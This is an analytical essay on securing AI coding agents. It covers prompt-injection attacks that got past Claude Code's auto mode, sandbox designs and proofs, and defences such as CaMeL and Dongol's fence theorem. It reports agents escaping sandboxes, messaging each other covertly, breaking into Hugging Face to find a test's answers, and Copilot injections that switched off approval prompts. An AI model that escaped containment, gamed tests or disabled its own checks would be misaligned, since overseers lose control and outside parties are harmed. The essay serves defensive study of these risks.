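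### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode in Trajectory Labs' test, so the bounds on the failure rate are calculated from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this reasoning to the common practice of trusting an agent with an action after ten clean approvals. Ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent.

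The bound is 0.4 per cent if n is the 720 attempts and 4.1 per cent if n is the 72 scenarios. Ji and colleagues faced the same choice, because a single prompt often led to several actions. They grouped all the actions from one prompt when calculating their margin of error. By the same reasoning, 72 is the safer number here.

The ten repeats are still useful. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a browser without extra safeguards, all the successful attacks came from a few scenarios in which about 43 per cent of attempts worked. Ten attempts at a scenario that weak would produce at least one success 99.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.57¹⁰). Trajectory Labs is therefore unlikely to have missed such a weakness in any of its 72 scenarios, but the repeats provide no evidence about scenarios it did not test. Up to about 4.1 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. If 43 per cent of attempts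 on those worked, the average success rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent. Combining the results for the three models would not lower these figures much, because all three faced the same scenarios.

Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, so the bounds do not cover an attacker who tunes attacks on auto mode itself. However many times the existing attacks fail, those results cannot bound how often new ones would succeed.

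The zero success rate also does not show how much auto mode contributed, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks worked on Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. That is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. Even if auto mode made no difference, a test of that size would produce zero successes about one time in seven.

### Anthropic's position since August

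Later in August, Rehberger's attack got past auto mode in most of his trials. Willison reported that in a few of them, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command. Blocking is usually the safer error for a classifier, but not once an attacker's program is already running.

Anthropic did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier and offers no security guarantee. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation and control over network access. That position is consistent with its August article, which accepted that some risk remained and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

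Rehberger thought Anthropic was sending mixed messages by publicising a zero per cent success rate and then ruling a working attack out of scope. Crosley thinks the two positions are compatible but that Anthropic should not have marketed the number as a property of the product. Crosley seems right, especially about a default setting, which reaches many people who will never read about its limits.

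Anthropic tightened auto mode soon afterwards. A release on 1 September ended automatic approval for several kinds of action, including fetching a cloud machine's credentials and evading network restrictions, unless the user has marked them as expected. Auto mode also began to ask the user once before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

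Users can also keep auto mode on but require human approval for selected actions. Anthropic's documentation explains how to do this for publishing code to a shared repository, for example. The simplest version of this rule checks only how a command begins, so the same action written differently can avoid the prompt. Anthropic recommends a stricter check for anyone who needs a firmer boundary. The testers in Anthropic's study approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session, when they were most alert, although people may well pay more attention to one prompt a day than to a hundred.

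## Sandboxes: flaws, misconfiguration and what can be proved

Anthropic, Rehberger and Willison tell users to rely on isolation in case an AI reviewer approves the wrong command, while AI Now doubts that sandboxes are strong enough for this. A sandbox limits what a command can reach without assessing whether the command is safe, so it should work equally well against an attacker's program and the model's own mistakes. Sandboxes failed several times in 2026, but in some of the worst cases somebody had left a connection open, and the program inside could get out without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

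### Three kinds of sandbox

To open a file or use a network, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. A sandbox adds rules about which requests succeed. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to fix the failing tests in a stranger's project. The sandbox might let commands read and change files in the project's folder but block everything else, including network connections and access to the folder that holds the programmer's passwords. An attacker can write a password-stealing program in countless ways, but every version has to request the same file, and the kernel will deny the request every time. Amer and colleagues proved that this kind of monitor can be perfect.

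The rules cover access and nothing more, so a program that may contact a website may be able to send the project there.

A process-level sandbox runs a program on the user's ordinary operating system, and the kernel enforces extra rules on that program and anything it starts. Claude Code and Codex use this kind on a programmer's own computer. It starts quickly and works directly on the real files. But the user has to trust the whole kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one computer runs only a fraction of them.

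A container gives the program its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network settings. It does not contain the user's passwords unless somebody puts them there. But it shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape, as it can from a process-level sandbox.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program that takes over that operating system is still inside the virtual machine, and can get out only through a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a kernel because it provides less, perhaps only a simulated disk and network card. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run its customers' programs, has about 50,000 lines of code, though it also relies on part of the host's Linux kernel.

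The user also has to trust any service that the sandboxed program can contact. A virtual machine connected to a badly protected server may be less secure than a process-level sandbox with no connections.

### Anderson's criteria

In 1972 James Anderson, in a study of computer security for the US Air Force, set out what an enforcement mechanism needs before anyone should depend on it:

- It is always invoked, so no access can go round it.
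- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot change it or its rules.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply these criteria to coding agents. They find that rules written in a prompt meet none of them, because the model can ignore the rules, other text can override them, and nobody can verify how the model will respond. They also looked in today's agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent, and 65 were missing, most of them protections.

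Checks that apply to only one tool often fail the first criterion. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that the shell could still make a file change that the file-editing tool had blocked.

Auto-review creates a different problem for Codex's sandbox. Because the AI reviewer can allow commands to run outside the sandbox, it becomes part of the boundary, and no one can verify a large language model by Anderson's criteria. For the sandbox to meet those criteria, a user has to disable the option to run commands outside it.

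Even a sandbox that meets all three criteria only separates the agent from the rest of the machine. Li and colleagues point out that it adds no protection inside the sandbox. If the agent needs a password for its work, a README written by a stranger can mislead the model into misusing that password. Preventing this requires rules about how data moves within the agent.

### Software flaws and open doors

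The two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox that AI Now cites, both since fixed, were in the software itself. The sandbox did not enforce the limits it should have, so even a user with perfect settings was exposed until the fix arrived. With a configuration error, the software follows its settings correctly, but somebody has chosen the wrong ones, so no update will help.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents caused by a configuration error. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. The earliest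 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because it had missed the records in its first search.

OpenAI's incident in July involved both software flaws and a questionable design. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The company had disabled internet access for many tasks, but it had left the sandboxes connected to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. On 26 May an agent got this service to contact an outside address on its behalf, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

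Agents that should have been working alone also used the service to leave each other messages. The agents caused so much activity that the service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, when agents found a new way to the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face in search of the answers to a security test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI's alarms led to an investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection.

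OpenAI (2026) at first described the environment as "highly isolated" and attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The flaw was real, but it gave access to the internet only because OpenAI had connected the sandboxes to an online service.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no isolation failed. On 20 September, another of OpenAI's research models got online from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* attributes this to a gap in the network filtering.

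| Case in 2026 | How the program got out | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Two flaws in the sandbox | Software flaw |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Internet access left on by mistake | Configuration error |
| OpenAI, May to July | Unknown flaws in a service the sandboxes could reach | Software flaws and a design choice |
| AI Security Institute, August | Testers had allowed internet access | Neither |
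| OpenAI, September | Gap in network filtering | Probably a configuration error |

The models in these incidents were not following an attacker's instructions, and in the tests they ran without their usual safeguards. This makes little difference for a sandbox, because it has to stop the same actions whatever causes them.

### Could basic engineering have prevented it?

In an interview that aired on 3 September, Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the July incident. She also objected to describing the models as if they had intentions, arguing that this lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility" while advertising how powerful its models are.

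The published timeline supports her on the main point. If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages into the sandboxes in advance, the agents would have had no online service to exploit. One of the company's teams also noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July breakdown did not know how significant it was. Copying the packages and acting on the May warning would have required no new research.

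"Perfectly" is harder to defend, because it implies that the agents would not have found another way. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described what happened when the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. By then OpenAI had every reason to get the basics right, but the models still escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated.

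If basic engineering can contain hundreds of capable agents, then a sandbox can be an impermeable layer, at least against agents like those. In that case, AI Now's doubt about sandboxes makes sense only as advice about the ones companies run. A hospital that buys a coding agent usually cannot tell whether the supplier did this basic engineering and would be unwise to assume it, which is a good argument for inspecting sandboxes.

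Anthropic's incidents are the clearest case of a missed basic precaution, and the company accepts that proper isolation would have prevented them. It still regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. When it re-examined its three main incidents, it found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them.

### Running strangers' code for a living

Cloud companies have been isolating hostile code for about twenty years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to almost anyone with a payment card, presumably including many criminals, and often run different customers' programs on the same physical machine. If customers could routinely break out of their virtual machines and read each other's data, the business would collapse.

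This isolation is not perfect. In September 2014, for example, Amazon had to restart up to a tenth of its rented machines to repair a flaw in its hypervisor before the details became public. Cloud providers keep the risk tolerable by watching for flaws and repairing them quickly, and banks and governments have accepted the remaining risk. The cloud is therefore strong evidence that sandboxes are useful and that even good ones can have flaws.

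Some providers also contain agents better than others. At Hugging Face, the agents from OpenAI's test got from a single server process to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. They also took over a customer's sandboxed application at another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI has not reported that they took control of Modal's whole platform, so the sandbox there may well have limited the damage. But even a sandbox that protects its host can endanger others if it has an open internet connection, and the agents could still use the captured application as a base for attacks elsewhere.

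A cloud provider has to protect itself and its other customers from the code a customer runs, but it does not have to protect that customer. If someone puts a company's passwords on a rented virtual machine and runs a harmful library there, the library can steal the passwords even if the hypervisor works flawlessly. Coding agents often put their users in this position, because they need access to the user's project and sometimes the user's accounts.

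### Proving that a wall holds

The seL4 kernel has stronger evidence behind it than a good track record. Its designers, a research group in Australia, kept it to about 8,700 lines of code. They wrote a specification, an exact mathematical description of everything the kernel is allowed to do, and in 2009 they completed a computer-checked proof that the code never does anything outside it, from any starting state and with any input. Later proofs showed that a kernel that meets the specification never lets a program change memory that the system's policy puts off limits.

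If the code always follows the description, and the description allows no forbidden change, then no program running on the kernel can make one. This holds even for programs that nobody has written yet, which no number of failed attacks could show. Within its assumptions, seL4 meets all three of Anderson's criteria.

The proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that pace, Firecracker would take about 115 person-years and the whole of Linux tens of thousands. Large kernels also change every day, so a proof of one would be out of date long before anyone finished it.

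AI may be removing this obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic carried out the project with a partner, Theorem. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, establishes that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error.

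That is a much smaller claim than the one about seL4. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time, for inputs up to a set size, and it rules out only memory errors, which attackers have often used to take over programs and escape from sandboxes. But OpenAI's package service seems to have failed mainly because it gave agents powers they should not have had, and a program can have that flaw without any memory error. To rule it out, somebody would have to specify what each user of the service may do and then prove that the service never allows more.

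### What the proofs leave out

Every such proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in most modern processors. They let programs read data that the software had correctly put off limits. A proof about the software could not have revealed these flaws, because they were in the hardware. The seL4 proofs also do not cover secrets that leak through timing, as when one program infers something about another from how long an operation takes.

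The proofs also assume that the sandbox is configured correctly. A verified kernel enforces whatever policy its owner gives it, so if the policy connects a sandbox to the internet, the kernel will provide the connection. The four incidents could still have happened if Anthropic's partner had run its exercises on fully verified software. It would have been much easier, and more useful, to test from inside the environment before each exercise whether the outside world was reachable.

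A proof covers only the component it describes. The seL4 kernel is small partly because it leaves file systems, network software and most other services to separate programs. An agent needs those services, and a flaw in one can expose whatever that service controls. A designer can use the kernel to limit the damage, but must correctly decide which services may communicate.

So an isolation layer can be impermeable to every program within a stated threat model. AI Now's claim holds for the sandboxes in current coding agents, none of which comes with a proof of this for the whole system, but not for every sandbox that engineers could build.

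### More skilful code inside the box

Most sandboxes have not been proved secure, and people trust them because few attackers have escaped. That record is weaker evidence of security if future attackers are better than past ones. The AI Security Institute measures how quickly AI models are improving as attackers by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company.

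The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

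GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12), the same kind of 95 per cent bound as for auto mode). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the models: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company network also has many machines, accounts and services, and a mistake in any of them may provide a way in, whereas a well-made sandbox offers very little to attack. The result therefore does not show how likely a model is to escape from a virtual machine. OpenAI's own test in October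 is closer to that question. The models did escape in that test, but the company's summary does not include the escape rate.

The institute's result does undermine the assumption that a complicated system is safe because specialists designed and reviewed it carefully. Finding an unplanned route through a hardened network used to take skilled people so much time that few attackers could afford it, but at $168 a run, many now can. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent may not even need the skill to escape its sandbox, because a highly capable model is already inside. The model's training and safeguards should make it refuse to attack the sandbox, but if the agent has been hijacked, those layers have already failed.

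A valid proof still holds as attackers improve, so even a better attacker has to look for an assumption that is false in practice, for example because the processor is faulty or a setting is wrong. For sandboxes without a proof, defenders can at least use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used several models to search a copy of its own research platform for configuration errors. The search found a previously unnoticed error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

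### OpenAI's new containment

OpenAI began to tighten its sandboxes in the summer. SecurityWeek reported that any work involving untrusted or model-written code now had to run in stronger sandboxes. The escape of 20 September came after that announcement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that the agent was online for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, and TechSpot reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October.

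On 18 November OpenAI described its new safety measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by staff and public release. The largest change is in research, where the strongest models now train without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment.

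OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that can stop any research job. OpenAI promises that a model's output will end within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that it will also end if the system itself breaks down. The second promise is more interesting, because a stop mechanism that fails along with everything else is of little use in an emergency. Li and colleagues found a small version of this problem in coding agents, which could report that they had stopped a task while its program kept running.

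Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but that time is counted only from when a person or a monitor decides to act. In the July incident, nearly all of the 54 days passed before anyone made that decision. The automatic stop should help if the monitoring detects the connection, but in that incident it would probably have had to detect one coming from the package service, not from the agent.

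OpenAI does not present any of this as proof. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arguments before continuing a major training run. It called full safety cases, the structured arguments used in other dangerous industries, an "aspirational north star" and said they were unlikely to be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power any time soon.

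Going offline removes many routes at once, and it is easier to check than a long list of permitted connections. A developer could have an agent review a stranger's library in a virtual machine with no passwords and no network, using packages copied in beforehand, and delete the machine afterwards. AI Now's attack would still run the attacker's program there, but the program would have little to steal and nowhere to send it. An agent that has to publish code, answer email or manage a company's servers cannot work this way, because those jobs need a connection to something valuable.

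## Designs that restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted content

A developer can limit what an agent may do after it reads a stranger's message, even when the agent needs access to something valuable, such as a mailbox. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not give a stranger access to its payment system, so a model should not have that access while it reads a stranger's email.

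Under this rule, what an agent is allowed to do depends on what it has read so far. A coding agent might start with permission to run commands and publish code. Once it has opened a stranger's README, it should be able to do only what the stranger could do anyway, such as suggest a change for someone else to review. Reading a message from the user's manager afterwards does not restore those permissions, because the stranger's text is still in the prompt.

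Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a similar standard for engineers. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs that each give up some flexibility.

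| Design | Example | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A shop's chatbot picks from a fixed list of actions, such as linking to the last order, and never reads the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | An assistant decides to read today's calendar and email it to the boss before it opens the calendar | Change the body of the email, but not the recipient |
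| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which calls the tools and the reading model | Change the values that the program works on |
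| Context minimisation | A car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's message into a database search and deletes the message before writing a reply | Affect the search, but not add instructions about the reply |

These designs use ordinary software to control which parts of an agent's work untrusted text can influence, rather than relying on a model to recognise an attack. The more useful designs let the text influence more of the work.

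### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design with a planning model and a reading model. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in the design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains both with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

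1. The planning model receives the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
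3. The reading model receives the notes and a narrow question, such as what Bob's email address is. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and keeps similar records for every other value. These records, called capabilities, can also list who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the records against a policy. If the policy trusts the address, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

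If an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the model that reads the notes has no tools. A false address is more dangerous. In the 2023 design, the assistant would have sent the document to whatever address the reading model returned, a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues found. In CaMeL, the false address still reaches the last step, but the policy treats it as untrusted.

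Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that writing the plan as a program also lets standard security tools analyse it to check whether it fits the user's goal. An ordinary agent gives these tools nothing to analyse in advance, because the model chooses each step after reading the previous result.

### What the protection costs

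Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated everyday tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. The agent solved 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without protection.

The loss in usefulness depends on the model, because the planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on cheaper models. In five of these tests, the attacks succeeded at most 2.8 per cent of the time, but the agents solved only 26.3 to 59.6 per cent of the tasks when there was no attack. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. This is good news for CaMeL, because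 models' progress in writing code over a year and a half has presumably made the planning easier.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, using GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. A filter called the Sanitizer needed only about half the usual input tokens, though nearly as many output tokens as CaMeL, and did as well or better in the security test. But defences with equally good scores have failed when attackers adapted to them. The test also only counts successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how CaMeL uses the extra computation to limit what a successful attack can do.

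That limit holds for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates parts of a job to others, and found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. An agent may correctly treat a database entry as untrusted, then include it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the entire request as coming from its user, so the untrusted text reaches its planning model. In their demonstration, this caused a system to send job applicants' details to an outsider.

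They solve this by sending the instructions and the untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second planning model receives only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. The small difference between the last two figures understates the benefit of separate channels, because 0.2 per cent is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who aimed at the gap could get through.

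### Security relative to a reference agent

In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published two papers that define what designs of this kind can guarantee and prove under what conditions those guarantees hold. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified every step.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, the software that allows or denies each action, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The traditional definition, noninterference, is too strict for this purpose because it requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times fails that test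 even when it works perfectly.

Under this definition, an agent leaks a pair of secrets if an attacker who supplies the same input in two runs, one with each secret, observes different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair it leaks, some attacker input would make the reference agent leak that pair too. An injection that makes the meeting assistant send the user's calendar is acceptable by this standard, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same calendar. An injection that makes it include a password-reset code is not acceptable, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

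The definition allows the real agent to leak a secret much faster than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a four-digit code is right. An attacker might need thousands of guesses to get the code from it, whereas an injection could make the real agent send the code at once. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes there is some guess to the reference agent that tells them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input cannot be chosen to suit the secret.

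### Why revoking tools is enough

Dongol's main result concerns a monitor called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. Dongol proves that this makes the agent relatively secure for every plan, whichever texts the model mistakes for instructions.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They behave identically until the first untrusted read, because there is no injected instruction to obey. After that read, the real agent may attempt an injected call at any point, but the monitor denies it. The denial does not change the data the plan is using or the tools the agent holds, and the attacker cannot observe it. The reference agent can wait during the failed attempt, and then both agents take the next step of the plan. Every run of the real agent therefore looks like a run of the reference agent to an outside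 observer.

This argument does not depend on how persuasive the injected text is, so the restriction applies equally to known attacks and to ones not yet invented.

A restriction can take effect too late to protect a secret. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. A similar problem arises when an agent handles several requests in a row. If the monitor restores the agent's tools for the next request while the old email is still in the prompt, the injection can make the agent use them. The agent therefore has to start a fresh session before its tools are restored.

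Dongol also examined 25 small example agents and found that if a user approves the use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval to send the attacker's message instead. If the user approves the exact message, the injection can send only that message. A prompt that asks "Allow email?" is therefore much weaker than one that shows the recipient and the full text, even if the user reads both prompts carefully.

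### From leaks to unwanted actions

An attacker may want to make the agent do something, such as pay a bill, rather than learn a secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the method to these cases. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever an attacker can change what it does, the reference agent could have taken the same actions in the same order, given the same trusted instructions.

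In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, an agent that obeys makes two payments and fails, because the reference agent never makes two. If the instruction is instead to change the payee to Mallory, an agent that obeys passes, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her as the payee.

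The fence theorem holds for relative integrity too. The drawback is clearest in a task from AgentDojo, in which a bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Revoking the payment tool when the agent opens the bill prevents the theft but also prevents the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees works better because it lets the agent pay the bill while blocking payments to accounts that are not on the list. An injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

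Dongol also modelled a flaw in the coding agent GitHub Copilot, which was made public in 2025. Text in a source file could lead the agent to switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. Requiring approval for the command did not help, because the agent was allowed to edit the settings that required approval. In the model, either a fence or settings that the agent cannot change would fix the flaw. Microsoft's later changes resemble the second fix.

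A system can pass both tests and still not be completely safe. In an online game about protecting passwords with language models, a single 18-character input got past the defences of 43 accounts. Dongol imagined a private record behind each account and found that the system passed both tests, since someone who knew the right password could have obtained any one of the records. The system failed a third, stricter test, because no single input to the reference agent would have opened all 43 accounts. Checking the password in ordinary code instead of with a model solved the problem.

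### What falls outside the guarantee

These proofs cover a worst-case model only within certain limits. The user's plan must come from a trusted planner, and the monitor must see every action. The main theorem also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call. If an injection can run a whole program inside the agent, the fence is enough only when a sandbox contains that program. Other exclusions are more technical:

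- The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.
- A tool's reply must not depend on the agent's call, which rules out a search engine that the attacker runs.
- The model must not decide when to obey an injection by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.
- The plan must not involve several agents.

The third of these excludes agents that try another way when the harness blocks an action, as Claude Code does in auto mode. A permanent fence may well work against them too, since it would deny every later attempt, but Dongol leaves that case to future work.

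A more important exclusion is any agent, such as Codex, whose model chooses every step as it goes. Such an agent has no plan that predates the untrusted content, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Dongol's analysis of Copilot avoids this problem by treating the steps the agent would have taken without an injection as its plan. This is reasonable for studying a known flaw, but it does not provide a guarantee for tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

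The definition also says nothing about whether the agent is useful. A monitor that denies every action is perfectly secure by this standard.

### False data and unwritten policies

An attacker who cannot change an agent's plan can still give the agent false information, as with the invoice that names Mallory as the payee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another example, an assistant that summarises job applications. Even with separate planning and reading models, a CV can lead the reading model to report more years of experience than the candidate has. The agent carries out the correct plan, but the summary is wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about forged requests applies here too.

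A false value can also affect which part of a plan the agent carries out. Dongol describes a program that asks the reading model a question about an email and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so a check on the message finds nothing wrong. But if the reading model also has access to the user's notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and the attacker learns something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

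Somebody also has to write the policy that restricts an agent. In the request about Bob's document, CaMeL works only if a policy states which addresses the assistant may trust. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining such policies burdens users, and that frequent requests for approval can tire them. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, and says he finds them difficult even after two decades of work on application security.

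Conventional software avoids much of this work because each program does a limited set of things. A phone app's developer can list the required permissions once, and users can accept or refuse them. An agent's needs change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on an entry in a project's issue list. The agent needs only to open that entry and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the agent needs different permissions, but by now its prompt may contain untrusted text. Clearing the prompt would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

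### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the general case for designs like these, arguing that an agent's security should never depend on the model behaving well. Just as an operating system does not trust the programs it runs, the software around a model should check every action against explicit rules, whether a bad action results from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims.

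The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. In one attack on Claude Code, a command that did not need the user's approval sent secrets to an outside server. A rule limiting where secret data may go would have prevented this even if no one recognised the attack.

The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The record of the past decade supports this, though it remains a conjecture. The paper is also candid about what its own approach still lacks, and lists three unsolved problems:

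- **Separating instructions from data.** Researchers have no way to build a language model that provably keeps the two apart. Agents also need to follow some instructions that they find, such as the documentation for a tool, so something has to decide when this is safe.
- **Writing policies that match what people mean.** A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has to become exact before software can enforce it. A language model can do the translation, but then the policy is only as reliable as that model.
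- **Tracking information through a model.** When a model combines text from several sources, software can only assume that the output depends on all of them. After a while, nearly everything carries nearly every label, and the labels stop being useful.

CaMeL avoids the first problem by never showing untrusted data to the planning model, but it does not solve the other two. For example, if the reading model summarises ten confidential emails, a cautious policy may let the assistant send the summary only to people allowed to read all ten, even if the summary draws on just one.

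Some critics object that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any system meant to restrict it, and OpenAI's incident in July seems to support them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the sandboxes in that incident broke well-known rules, since the package service could make requests that nobody checked. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a better system would have stopped those agents. The paper concedes that such systems are hard to build, especially around large, general-purpose services.

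To write the rules, the defender has to list the actions that matter. This is a fairly small job for an email assistant but a much larger one for a coding agent with a shell tool.

### Reviewing a stranger's code

Coding is difficult for all these designs because an agent cannot plan a fix for failing tests before it has seen the error messages. A design that revoked the shell tool when the agent opened the first untrusted file would stop it from running the tests, but letting it run them means executing untrusted code.

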